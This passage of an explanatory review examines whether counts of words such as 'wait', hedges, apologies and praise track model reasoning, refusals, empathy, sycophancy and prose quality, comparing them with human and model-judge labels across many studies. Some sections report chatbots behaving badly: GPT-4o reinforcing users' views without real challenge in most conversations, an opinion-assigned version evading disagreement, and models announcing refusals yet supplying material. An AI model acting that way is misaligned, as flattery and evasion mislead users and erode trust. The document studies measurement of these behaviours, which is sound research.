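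The reward in this kind of training depends only on the final answer, and every token in a reply shares the credit. A word that tends to occur in successful replies can therefore become more common even if it contributes nothing, and a model can keep a useful habit but express it in different words. So more frequent use of "wait" during training doesn't show that the model has learned to reflect, especially if nobody has measured how often the base model wrote it.

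The 17 runs don't show that checking is unnecessary either. Several come from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, where GPT-4o found more and more checking in the traces while the keywords stayed rare. The runs also cover only Qwen and Mistral models with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), all trained on mathematics in English. Much larger models might behave differently.

### Testing "wait" as an alarm

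If a model does write "wait", the word may still be informative. To test this, Kou and colleagues took a stretch of correct steps for each problem and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions, and a program recorded whether a *revision marker*, a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" that seems to signal rechecking, appeared within two sentences.

A marker after the error counts as a hit, and a marker after the correct version counts as a false alarm. From the hit rate (HR) and the false-alarm rate (FA), signal detection theory gives two numbers:

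$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The *sensitivity* $d'$ measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps. A model that wrote "wait" equally often after both would have a $d'$ of 0, however often it wrote it. (This differs from the hedge counter's sensitivity in the previous section, which corresponds to the hit rate.) The *criterion* $c$ measures how readily the model writes the marker. A lower $c$ means the model writes it more readily.

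These are the results for "wait" alone in OLMo-3:

| | After an error | After correct steps | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, $z$ is 0.63 for the hit rate and −0.66 for the false-alarm rate. Their difference is the $d'$ of 1.29, and they nearly cancel when added, so $c$ is close to zero. For revision markers of any kind, the outcome Kou and colleagues had fixed in advance, $d'$ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and $c$ fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

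Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning would turn "wait" into a habit with little connection to errors. The connection became stronger instead, which is encouraging for metrics that count such words. But the model also became more likely to write "wait" after steps without errors. In one problem that it solved both before and after training, it used the word 10 times before and 36 times after, in traces of broadly similar length, and the later uses included "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

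Errors are also more common in the test than they usually are, because half of the continuations follow one. If only one step in 20 contained an error and the rates in the table still held, about 11% of the base model's "waits" and about 13% of the trained model's would follow an error. The rest would be false alarms. The planted errors were all arithmetical, and a model may react differently to a flawed argument or to its own mistake.

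### A judge that reversed the trend

Kou and colleagues used both people and model judges to test whether OLMo-3 really revised its work more often after training. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed 60 sentences, some from the base model and some from late in the reinforcement learning, and agreed on whether each one revised something. They labelled the sentences blind. Two model judges labelled the same sentences.

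| Labels from | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late in training | Kappa with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B (main judge) | 26.0% | 12.9% | .64 |
| gpt-oss-20b (second judge) | 1.5% | 12.9% | .71 |

The panel's labels showed revisions becoming much more common, and the second judge's labels closely matched them. The main model judge's labels showed revisions becoming half as common, and also showed a decline across the full set of traces. The plain count of "wait" rose, so in this case it was more accurate than the main judge about the direction of the change.

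The judge's uneven errors distorted the comparison, even though a kappa of .64 would pass many validation checks. The judge labelled some of the base model's sentences as revisions when the panel didn't. The researchers sampled sentences with and without markers separately, then weighted the percentages to represent whole traces. Sentences without markers make up most of a trace, so a few wrong labels on them could change the estimate a lot while barely affecting kappa.

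The audit is small, and the panel's 15.9% has a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%. The annotators settled on one label per sentence through discussion, so their independent agreement is unknown. The later sentences come from the last checkpoint according to the main text, but from step 1,900, when "wait" was near its peak, according to the appendix. The main judge is a small model from 2024. The result is best read as proof that such a reversal can happen with a judge of apparently decent quality, without indicating how often it does.

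### Whether second looks change the answer

A reasoning model can really recheck its work without changing its answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every line where a trace arrived at a possible answer, and people who checked 426 of the identified lines accepted 94%. The study counted everything between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

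More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so scores based on the number of reflections would be highest where checking was least needed.

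This definition leaves out any check made before the first answer. In the shop example, the model's one real check, on the $20 rise, happens before it has a final price, so it wouldn't count. Kang and colleagues therefore measured how often models correct a finished answer, and their figures don't include mistakes caught along the way. Confirming a right answer isn't a fault, and a reader who grades reasoning may well want to see it.

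Reflections in training data unexpectedly improved models' first answers, but evidently didn't teach the models to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces off after the first possible answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned two models on each version with the same total number of tokens. With traces from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from getting the first answer right more often, and only 0.3 points came from later reflections.

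In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) went further and stopped models from writing the words at all. Their method, NoWait, sets the score of each listed word so low that the model almost never picks it. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify", as well as everyday words such as "but", "now" and "any". The table compares accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and on EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images.

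| Model and test | Normal accuracy | With the words banned | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
| QvQ-72B, EMMA-mini | 32.0% | 28.0% | −26% |
| Kimi-VL, EMMA-mini | 34.8% | 27.5% | −60% |

On mathematics, the ban reduced accuracy little or not at all, but the gains were also small. QwQ-32B gave two more correct answers out of 150. Replies that exceeded the token limit counted as wrong, so shortening them may have made a few more count as correct. Both models lost accuracy on all four image tests, by 0.1 to 7.3 points.

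The ban also didn't stop the models from checking their work. In an example that Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B still reviewed its work without the banned words, but less often and at more useful points. So a model can stop using the words and still do some of the checking, as in the reinforcement-learning runs. However, researchers disagree about whether such bans are harmless. Kou and colleagues cite a study by Chen Qian and colleagues in which suppressing such words lowered accuracy.

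### Length, review and abandoned branches

To control for question difficulty, Feng and colleagues had each of ten models answer 300 mathematics problems and 198 science questions 16 times each. They subtracted the question's average length and average correctness from each trace's length and correctness (1 or 0), then correlated the two differences.

They tested three measures. Length was a count of characters. The *review share* was the proportion of characters in passages that reviewed earlier work. To calculate it, a program split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and a model judge labelled each piece as progress or review, agreeing with human labels 90% of the time. The review share therefore measures reviewing more directly than a word count does. For the *failed-step fraction*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned the trace into a diagram of steps and marked the steps in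 abandoned branches. The fraction is the proportion of steps marked, so a trace with four of its 16 steps in an abandoned branch has a failed-step fraction of 0.25.

Among answers to the same question, those with shorter traces or less review were more often right in most models. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent measure, with a significant negative correlation with correctness in all ten models on both sets of questions. Whether more review went with correct answers depended on the model and the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics traces were more often right when they contained more review, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more review on the easier mathematics problems.

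A model may review its work because it has already gone wrong, in which case the error caused the review. Feng and colleagues tried to test for causation in two ways. First, they generated 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, which raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. This shows that the measure can find good answers, but not that abandoned branches cause bad ones, since the measure would work just as well if those branches were only a symptom of errors.

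In the other, more informative experiment, they took traces that had ended in a wrong answer, removed an abandoned branch and everything after it, and had the model continue from there. For comparison, the model also continued from the same traces with the branch left in.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
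| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to influence a model after it has backtracked. That is plausible, but part of the gain could have another explanation. All of these traces were known to end badly, so rewinding to an earlier point gives the model more room to take a different path, whatever the removed text contained. They did not include a condition that removed an equally long stretch of successful steps, which would have tested this.

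The failed-step fraction requires a capable model to diagram the reasoning, so it is no longer a surface feature. It takes far more compute than counting "wait" and needs the same validation as any other judge.

### Correct, well rated or good to learn from

"Good reasoning" can mean that a trace reaches the right answer, that a reader or judge rates it highly, or that another model improves by training on it. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on the same traces, along with a keyword score.

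The score comes from LIMO, a small mathematics training set whose makers used it to filter examples. Length contributes 30% of the score, "check" and "verify" 20%, "perhaps" and "might" 25%, and "therefore" and "since" 25%. Yang and colleagues divided the word counts by trace length and put all four parts on a common scale before adding them.

Eleven "teacher" models each solved 5,000 problems, and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five smaller "student" models on each teacher's traces. They then correlated the average score of each teacher's traces with how well the students did afterwards.

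| Measure of the teacher's traces | Average rank correlation with students' accuracy |
|---|---|
| LIMO keyword score | .65 |
| Length alone | .53 |
| Model judge's rating | .52 |
| Share of correct answers | .33 |

A surface proxy made from three pairs of common words and a length count predicted the value of training data better than a judge that rated accuracy, rigour, completeness, efficiency and presentation. But each correlation rests on only 11 teachers, and with a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about .62 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The gap between .65 and .52 could easily be due to chance. The correlation for correct answers is low partly because the teachers' accuracy on these problems varied little, from 77.6% to 85.9%.

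The ranking changed slightly when Yang and colleagues used the measures to choose individual traces. For each problem, they picked the best of 33 traces by one measure, then trained the students on the chosen traces. Averaged over the five students, accuracy was 44.0% with random choice, 47.8% with the keyword score and 48.5% with the judge's rating. The judge's rating gave better results for four of the five students.

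How useful a trace is for training also depends on the student model, which a count made on the trace alone cannot capture. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.1% on the test problems and Qwen3-8B scored 82.5%, but the smallest student reached 29.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 34.2% after training on Qwen3-8B's. The best predictor, with a correlation of .86, used the student's probabilities to find traces that were unfamiliar to it but not too far from what it might have written.

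Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured usefulness without any training by giving small models growing portions of a trace from one of 12 reasoning models and checking how often they could then finish the problem. This kind of usefulness had a weak negative correlation with the reasoning model's own accuracy (−.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. One likely reason is that a strong model can skip steps that a weaker one needs.

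This evidence gives developers some reason to filter training data with the LIMO score. It doesn't support using the score to judge whether a chatbot's reasoning is sound, because the students' later accuracy doesn't measure the soundness of the traces they learned from.

### Predicting errors in one model and comparing several

Several research groups use surface cues in a single reasoning trace to estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues use hedges and similar words in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025). Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) use SELFDOUBT, their hedge-to-verify ratio. Devic, Peale and colleagues argue for using length in *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025).

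The findings above give good reason to expect such methods to work. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" far more often after an error than after correct steps, and longer answers to the same question were more often wrong in most of the models that Feng and colleagues tested. They had to remove the effect of question difficulty from their analysis, but here it helps. If hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers, a long trace is a useful warning to a user deciding whether to double-check an answer, whatever caused the length.

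Comparing models is different, because each has its own threshold for using a word. The hit and false-alarm rates for "wait" in OLMo-3 show how this can go wrong. Suppose that the base model makes an error in 40% of its steps and the trained model in only 10%, and that both write "wait" at the rates Kou and colleagues measured:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with an error (assumed) | 40% | 10% |
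| Steps followed by "wait" | 31% | 30% |
| Chance of an error if "wait" follows | 61% | 24% |
| Chance of an error if it doesn't | 31% | 4% |

Within each model, "wait" is a sign of error. A step followed by "wait" is twice as likely to be wrong as other steps in the base model, and about six times as likely in the trained one. But the two models write the word after almost the same share of steps, even though one makes four times as many errors as the other, so an evaluator who compared their word rates would conclude that they were equally reliable. In the base model, a step followed by "wait" has a 61% chance of being wrong, but applying that figure to the trained model would be badly misleading. The method also can't be used on a model like Open-Reasoner-Zero, which hardly ever writes the word.

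Feng and colleagues found the same problem with features of style, which varied between models and had no consistent relationship with accuracy. They therefore estimated every correlation within a single model and relied only on patterns that recurred across models. Kou and colleagues recommend measuring what a marker signals separately for each checkpoint, for instance with planted errors. They also predicted that uncertainty scores that treat hedges and markers as literal signs of uncertainty would become less accurate as reinforcement learning continued. They didn't test this, so it isn't known how quickly a score calibrated on one version of a model becomes outdated on the next.

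## Phrase counts compared with judgements of conversation and prose

A cue list that is reliable for one model can also be unreliable for another in ordinary conversation. There is usually no correct answer to check the list against, so the reference labels are opinions, from people or model judges, on whether a reply hedges, refuses, flatters or reads badly. A count can track some of these behaviours well because they consist largely of saying certain words, but others depend on what the previous speaker said or on who is reading.

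### One hedging list on three sets of models

*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models reply to each other on a forum. One model replied to a post, and a second model replied after reading the post and the first reply. A program checked each reply for hedging (softening a claim), challenge (disputing the previous message) and repair (correcting an error or misunderstanding). Each behaviour had its own list of cues, with 18 for hedging, 26 for challenge and 19 for repair, and the program marked the behaviour as present if the reply contained any cue on that list.

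To check the lists, a model judge, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled 10,000 replies from each of three sets of models for all three behaviours. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each list and the judge.

| Models that wrote the replies | Hedging | Challenge | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models from four families | .70 | .05 | .01 |
| Four models trained from one Llama base | .38 | .03 | .03 |
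| Two models trained from one Qwen base | .14 | .03 | .01 |

The hedging list agreed well with the judge on the first set. This supports using the list to measure softened claims, but not honest uncertainty. The judge only decided whether a reply softened a claim, and a model can soften a claim it has no reason to doubt.

The same 18 cues did much worse on the other two sets. Kappa falls when a behaviour is rare, but hedges weren't rare here. The list found them in 16% to 40% of the Llama replies, depending on which two models were talking. A likelier reason is that both sets include a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The Llama version, R1-Distill, reasons at length before it gives its reply, so its hedging rate depends on which part of the text the program searches. These are the shares of replies with at least one hedge:

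| Model, all from the same Llama base | Full reply | Last paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 93.3% | 22.2% |
| Meta's own chat version | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Tülu-DPO | 32.4% | 24.0% |
| Tülu-RLVR | 28.9% | 24.2% |

R1-Distill hedges far more often than the other three models over the full reply, but least often in the last paragraph. Zhang and colleagues used the last paragraph as their main measure because the other models in a discussion see the conclusion but not the reasoning. This measure makes sense for R1-Distill, but it misses real hedges in other models' replies. About a quarter of the Tülu-DPO replies that contain a hedge have none in the last paragraph.

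If the judge read whole replies while the program searched only last paragraphs, they would disagree most about R1-Distill. The low kappas would then partly reflect the difference in text rather than a fault in the list. R1-Distill may also write "perhaps" and "I think" out of habit, a possibility Zhang and colleagues raise. Either way, the .70 from ordinary chat models is no evidence that the list works on a reasoning model.

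### "Good point" as a repair

The near-zero kappas for challenge and repair are easier to explain, because the paper prints its cue lists. The repair cues include "good point", "valid point", "I agree" and "you're right". People use these phrases to take back a mistake, but also to open a friendly reply when there was no mistake. "Sorry" counts as a repair even in "sorry to hear that". The challenge cues include "but" and "however", so "I love this, but I'd add one thing" counts as a challenge.

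The program also ignores word boundaries, which causes more errors. "Correct" is a repair cue and "incorrect" is a challenge cue, so a reply that calls the previous message incorrect counts as both. "How so" also matches "how some". Even the hedging list has this fault, because "AI thinks" contains "i think". "AI thinks" probably appears in the opening posts, which came from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents.

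The list also marked the two behaviours more often than the judge did, in 3% to 13% of replies compared with 0.3% to 3.6%. This difference alone limits kappa. If a list marks 10% of replies and a judge marks 1%, kappa can't exceed about .17, even if the list catches every reply that the judge marks. The observed values were lower still. Raw agreement stayed above 87%, but only because both left most replies unmarked.

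The list was not necessarily wrong, because Zhang and colleagues had no human labels and the judge may have missed real repairs. They therefore treated the challenge and repair results as exploratory and based their main claim on hedging alone.

### The objection to a kappa of .38

In the Llama set, R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its last paragraphs when it replied to another copy of itself, but in only 16% when it replied to either Tülu model. The difference was 18.2 percentage points before rounding, while the largest hedging gap between model families was 7.5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's family does not reliably predict how it will behave in conversation, and that its later training can matter more.

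The list's kappa of only .38 on these replies is an obvious objection. They answer first that the tests are paired. Both sides use the same posts, replying model and cues, so a constant error cancels out. If 4 points of each figure were false hits, the true rates would be 30% and 12%, and the difference would still be 18 points.

This works only if the errors don't vary with the partner, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They might vary because R1-Distill repeats a partner's "perhaps" and "I think" without softening anything. Replies were also limited to 300 tokens. If R1-Distill reached the limit while still reasoning, its last paragraph would be reasoning, which is full of hedges. This would produce a gap if it happened more often with one partner than with another. Pairing holds the post constant but doesn't equalise the length of the replies, although the paper suggests that it does,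 and a longer last paragraph has more room for a hedge.

In the second part of the answer, Zhang and colleagues removed the ten cues whose use differed most between model families and repeated the analysis on a broader collection of 11 models. The largest gap between training methods fell from 10.4 to 6.5 points and the largest gap between families fell from 7.5 to 4.6, so the training gap was still 1.4 times the family gap. The ordering evidently doesn't depend on a few words, though both gaps shrank by more than a third. But the cues were removed because they separate families, and the objection concerns words that reasoning training might have made habitual, which may still be on the list.

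R1-Distill very probably uses more hedging words when it talks to a copy of itself. The gap was 14.8 points in a separate run where every model had instructions to act as a thoughtful sceptic. It is less certain whether R1-Distill also softens its claims more. Human labels for a few hundred of its replies to each partner would help a lot in answering that question.

### Word lists for relationship advice

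van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, checked word lists against people instead of a model judge. The study compares advice from four inexpensive models with top-voted comments on 11,565 posts in r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum. Two of its measures are ratios between opposing lists. The certainty ratio is the number of boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely", divided by the number of boosters and hedges together. The leave ratio does the same with words such as "divorce" and "break up" against words such as "stay" and "communicate".

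| Measure | Reddit comments | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ratio | .42 | .15 to .28 |
| Leave ratio | .58 | .20 to .40 |
| Therapy words per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7 to 11.0 |

By these measures, the models hedge more than the commenters, recommend leaving less often and sound more like therapists. To check this, two coders each read 50 pairs of texts, each pair containing a comment and a model's reply to the same post. They judged which text was more certain, which was more in favour of leaving and which sounded more like a therapist, or marked the two as equal.

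| Quality | Same choice, when both coders saw a difference | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 24 of 25 pairs | Human reply more certain in 72% |
| Leaving | 20 of 20 pairs | Human reply more leave-oriented in 76% |
| Therapeutic framing | 44 of 44 pairs | Model's reply more therapeutic in 96% |

The coders agreed with each other about the direction of differences, and the overall direction of their choices matched the word lists. They agreed less about whether there was a difference at all. In half of the pairs, at least one coder saw no difference in certainty, and van Nuenen calls the reliability between the coders uneven.

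The study does not report how often the lists and the coders picked the same reply within a pair, and this can't be inferred from matching overall shares. If the lists, like the coders, rated the human reply as more certain in 72% of pairs, but did so independently of the coders' choices, the two would still agree on $0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 60\%$ of pairs. The check therefore supports statements about thousands of replies taken together, which is all that van Nuenen claims for the lists, but it doesn't show that they can classify a single reply.

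Phrase counts may miss or misscore language that a reader would recognise as giving permission to act. Van Nuenen's example of a commenter giving such permission includes "You are allowed to have friends" and ends "Start making an exit plan." The printed permission list has "you're allowed to" but not "you are allowed to", and the quoted lines contain none of the study's ten words for leaving. "You can leave" is on the permission list, but "can" is also on a list of words for uncertainty, so the phrase lowers another of the study's scores for directive language.

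One of the main findings also needs care because van Nuenen used the same words to select posts and to measure the comments on them. In the 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments used words for leaving, the top comments had a leave ratio of .87, compared with .34 to .57 for the models' replies. Selecting posts this way meant the human figure was bound to be high, and it also explains part of why the gap widens as the selection threshold rises. The models' ratios were higher on these posts than on the full set, which at least suggests that use of these words depends on the situation.

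### An empathy score made of hedges

A score's name can be misleading when its list mixes two kinds of word. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compares 199 remarks by people running staged design meetings with remarks Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the same moments. One of the paper's scores is the number of empathy and hedging terms divided by the number of words. The people's remarks scored higher, by a small but statistically significant margin.

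| | People | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging terms | 116 | 94 |
| Empathy terms | 3 | 30 |
| Average words per remark | 23.5 | 38.5 |

The people used about 25 hedging terms per 1,000 words and Llama about 12, but Llama used more empathy terms, about 3.9 per 1,000 words to the people's 0.6. The people have the higher combined score only because hedges are so much more common than empathy terms. Khan and colleagues found this by splitting the score into its parts, and they describe the result as a difference in hedging rather than empathy. They also dropped a measure of how directive each remark was, because its labels agreed with human labels no better than chance (kappa = −.02).

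Counting only the empathy terms wouldn't show that Llama was more empathic, since the study has no empathy ratings to compare them with. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. Three language models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, and other people rated the replies. The models' average empathy ratings ranged from 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for the human writers.

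Annotators also marked where each reply used any of ten tactics, such as validation (telling people that their feelings are reasonable), paraphrasing what they wrote, or giving advice. The researchers turned each reply into a string of letters, one per tactic, and looked for a pattern that fitted as many of the models' replies as possible. The pattern begins with paraphrasing and validation, sometimes after an opening such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then alternates between stretches of advice, information or paraphrase and stretches of reassurance or encouragement. It fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. In a second study, with newer models and 1,000 Reddit comments, a model classifier labelled the tactics, and the pattern fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6.4% of the comments.

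The human figure of 6.4% overstates how much more varied the human comments were, because about 68% of them shared a personal experience. The pattern has no place for that tactic, which the models in the first study never used. The pattern is also quite loose, since it allows several tactics in any order within each stretch. The regularity is still real, because the pattern also fitted models that weren't used to design it.

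A list of stock phrases would miss most of the template in the models' replies. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is easy to list, but paraphrasing, which occurred in 97% to 100% of the models' replies in the first study, takes its words from the post being answered. Raters ranked the models above the human writers, and a metric that penalised replies for following a template would have reversed that order. The template may not have caused the higher ratings, since the models' replies also differed from the human ones in other ways. Gueorguieva and colleagues also expect people to notice the template after several conversations, which ratings of single replies can't capture.

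### Refusals without apologies

Refusals seem easy to detect by keyword matching because they are usually explicit. When filtering out failed outputs, for example, Khan and colleagues discarded any response that contained one of seven phrases, including "as an AI", "I cannot" and "I'm unable".

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for how well such a list could do at best. It tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests, 132 of them from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for testing which unsafe requests a model declines. GPT-5.5 classified the replies. On 100 examples that people had also labelled, its agreement with them on whether the tested model had complied had a kappa of .86. The labels describe what the model did, whatever it said it was doing, because the two can differ. A model may announce a refusal and then provide the material, or do the opposite, and a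 keyword matcher gets both cases wrong.

Of the replies that did not comply, 90% contained a phrase that directly refused the request, and the other 10% only implied the refusal. Even a complete list of direct refusal phrases would therefore miss about one refusal in ten, which is still good compared with the repair list.

The list is hard to keep complete. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%. A matcher that looked for "sorry" and "apologize" would have shown refusals almost disappearing, although the models still refused. Rates also differ within a generation. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%, so the same matcher would catch more than four times as large a share of the bigger model's refusals. Other refusal wording changes too. Li and colleagues quote a refusal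 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that includes "I cannot", one of the seven phrases above, and one by Claude Opus 4.6 that begins "I'm not going to help with this", which matches none of them.

### Praise and sycophancy

Flattering phrases are easy to list, but a model can praise people while disagreeing with them, and it can be sycophantic without any praise. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. One version of the chatbot had no assigned opinion, and two others had instructions to defend opposite sides. A model judge, checked against two people, coded 452 conversations. It counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion without any real challenge to it.

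Enthusiastic praise for the user's insight occurred in 94% to 99% of conversations, whichever version people talked to. Sycophancy fell from 98% without an assigned opinion to 87% with one. A yes-or-no check for praise would barely detect that drop because nearly every conversation contains praise. Counting every instance of praise might detect it better, though Frantzi and colleagues did not test a phrase count.

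A hedge count also can't distinguish evasion from honest uncertainty. The version of the chatbot that had to argue that feminism has gone too far hedged in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% for the other two. It also changed the subject about twice as often, and when users disagreed, it engaged with their reasons only 24.5% of the time. Frantzi and colleagues interpret this as evasion, but a metric that treated hedges as a sign of honest uncertainty would have given this version the highest score.

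People in sycophantic conversations felt that the chatbot agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive than people in other conversations did. Their opinions did not change detectably more or less, though this is weak evidence because only about 40 of the conversations were not sycophantic. A count of flattering phrases could therefore appear to measure quality if researchers checked it against users' satisfaction, even if it did not predict changes of opinion.

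### Editors who disagreed about slop

Human labels can be the main obstacle to checking a metric of prose quality. "Slop" is an informal word for low-quality text that seems to come from a language model. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts what they meant by it and identified seven kinds of fault, including irrelevance, thin content, factual errors and an unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted the faults.

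The three pairs of editors had kappas of −.12, .01 and .11 on the yes-or-no verdict, about what chance would produce. They agreed more on the news articles alone. They also highlighted much the same parts of the articles, with a paragraph-level overlap between two editors of .64 to .80. Apparently they noticed the same weak passages but disagreed about whether those passages made the whole text slop.

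Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the human verdicts from several groups of automatic measures. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen slop text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-slop text. Guessing gives .50. Measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses nest and how many noun phrases a text contains, did best, at .64 with one statistical method and .68 with another. Measures of vocabulary did worse, and adding them to the structural ones did not improve the predictions.

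This result is discouraging for lists of overused words but doesn't rule them out. The editors agreed so little that no measure could have predicted all their verdicts well. The test also mixed articles of about 870 words with answers of about 55, and differences in sentence structure may partly reflect the difference between these two kinds of text.

Model judges did no better. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the editors' full guide and had kappas between −.01 and .03 with the editors. They called 3% to 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called 34% slop. In a separate test, GPT-5 checked the news articles for one kind of fault at a time. It found at least one fault in 80% of them, and the editors found one in 82%. The editors had found faults in 81% of the articles GPT-5 flagged. Picking articles at random would give about the same figure, although Shaib and colleagues take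 the result as broad agreement about which articles have faults.

The number of passages the editors highlighted was the best predictor of their verdicts, with a correlation of .63. This is partly circular because the same people did both, and an editor who has just called a text slop may look harder for faults. The faults that mattered also varied with the purpose of the text, so a single slop score would have to weight the same fault differently for short answers and news articles. Factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors of the verdict in the short answers, while verdicts on the news articles depended more on relevance, tone and coherence.

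### Similar meaning and judged closeness

In one study of legal writing, embedding similarity did worse than plain word overlap, even though it compares meanings. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 changes to Romanian law and had them write the official justification for each. A model judge rated how close each of the 450 results came to the real document on a scale from 1 to 5. The table compares the average ratings with word overlap (ROUGE-1) and embedding similarity.

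| Model | Judged closeness | ROUGE-1 | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | .428 | .758 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | .412 | .792 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | .435 | .735 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | .332 | .783 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | .328 | .763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | .317 | .760 |

Across these six averages, judged closeness correlates at .98 with ROUGE-1 and −.12 with embedding similarity. GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini have the same rating but the highest and lowest embedding similarity of the six models. Perhaps embedding similarity mostly reflected that every text was about the right law, while word overlap also reflected whether the texts used the terms and institutions named in the official document.

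The .98 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because most of it comes from the gap between two clusters of three models each, as with BLEU's first results. Within the top cluster, ROUGE-1 varies although the ratings are nearly equal. The ratings also come from a model judge and measure closeness to an official text, which may itself contain poor arguments.

### Behaviours close to their wording

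The judge and human labels in the refusal study covered both specific phrases and broader moves, so the study gives some idea of which behaviours are closely tied to specific wording. The table shows the kappa between GPT-5.5 and the human labels on 77 refusals.

| Feature of the refusal | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Apology or regret | .93 |
| Concern for the user's feelings or welfare | .93 |
| Offer to help with something else | .92 |
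| Phrase that directly turns down the request | .88 |
| Actual help with something safer | .61 |
| Suggestion that another course would be morally better | .59 |

The features with high agreement are mostly ones that a well-kept phrase list could also find, although a judge is not a word count. Writing "I'm sorry" in a refusal is more or less an apology, and direct refusals and softened claims can also be identified mostly from their wording. Recognising that a reply recommends a better course, however, requires comparing the recommendation with the original request. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a kappa of .96 with people on apologies but only .24 on such suggestions.

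Wording is a weaker sign of challenge, repair and paraphrase because each depends on how a reply relates to the message before it. "You're right" is a repair only if the speaker had been wrong. Sycophancy depends on the user's opinion and on whether the chatbot ever contests it, so identifying it may require reading the whole conversation.

Phrase counts can measure only part of empathy. Expressions of concern are easy to recognise, as the .93 shows, but counting them doesn't measure their effect on the reader. Li and colleagues found refusals that expressed concern by implying that the user was mentally ill, which could easily offend. Whether text is slop also depends on the reader, and on the text's purpose. Wording is a weaker guide to honest uncertainty than to hedging. A model can write "probably" before a wild guess or a well-founded estimate, and telling them apart requires knowing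 how often the model is right when it uses the word.

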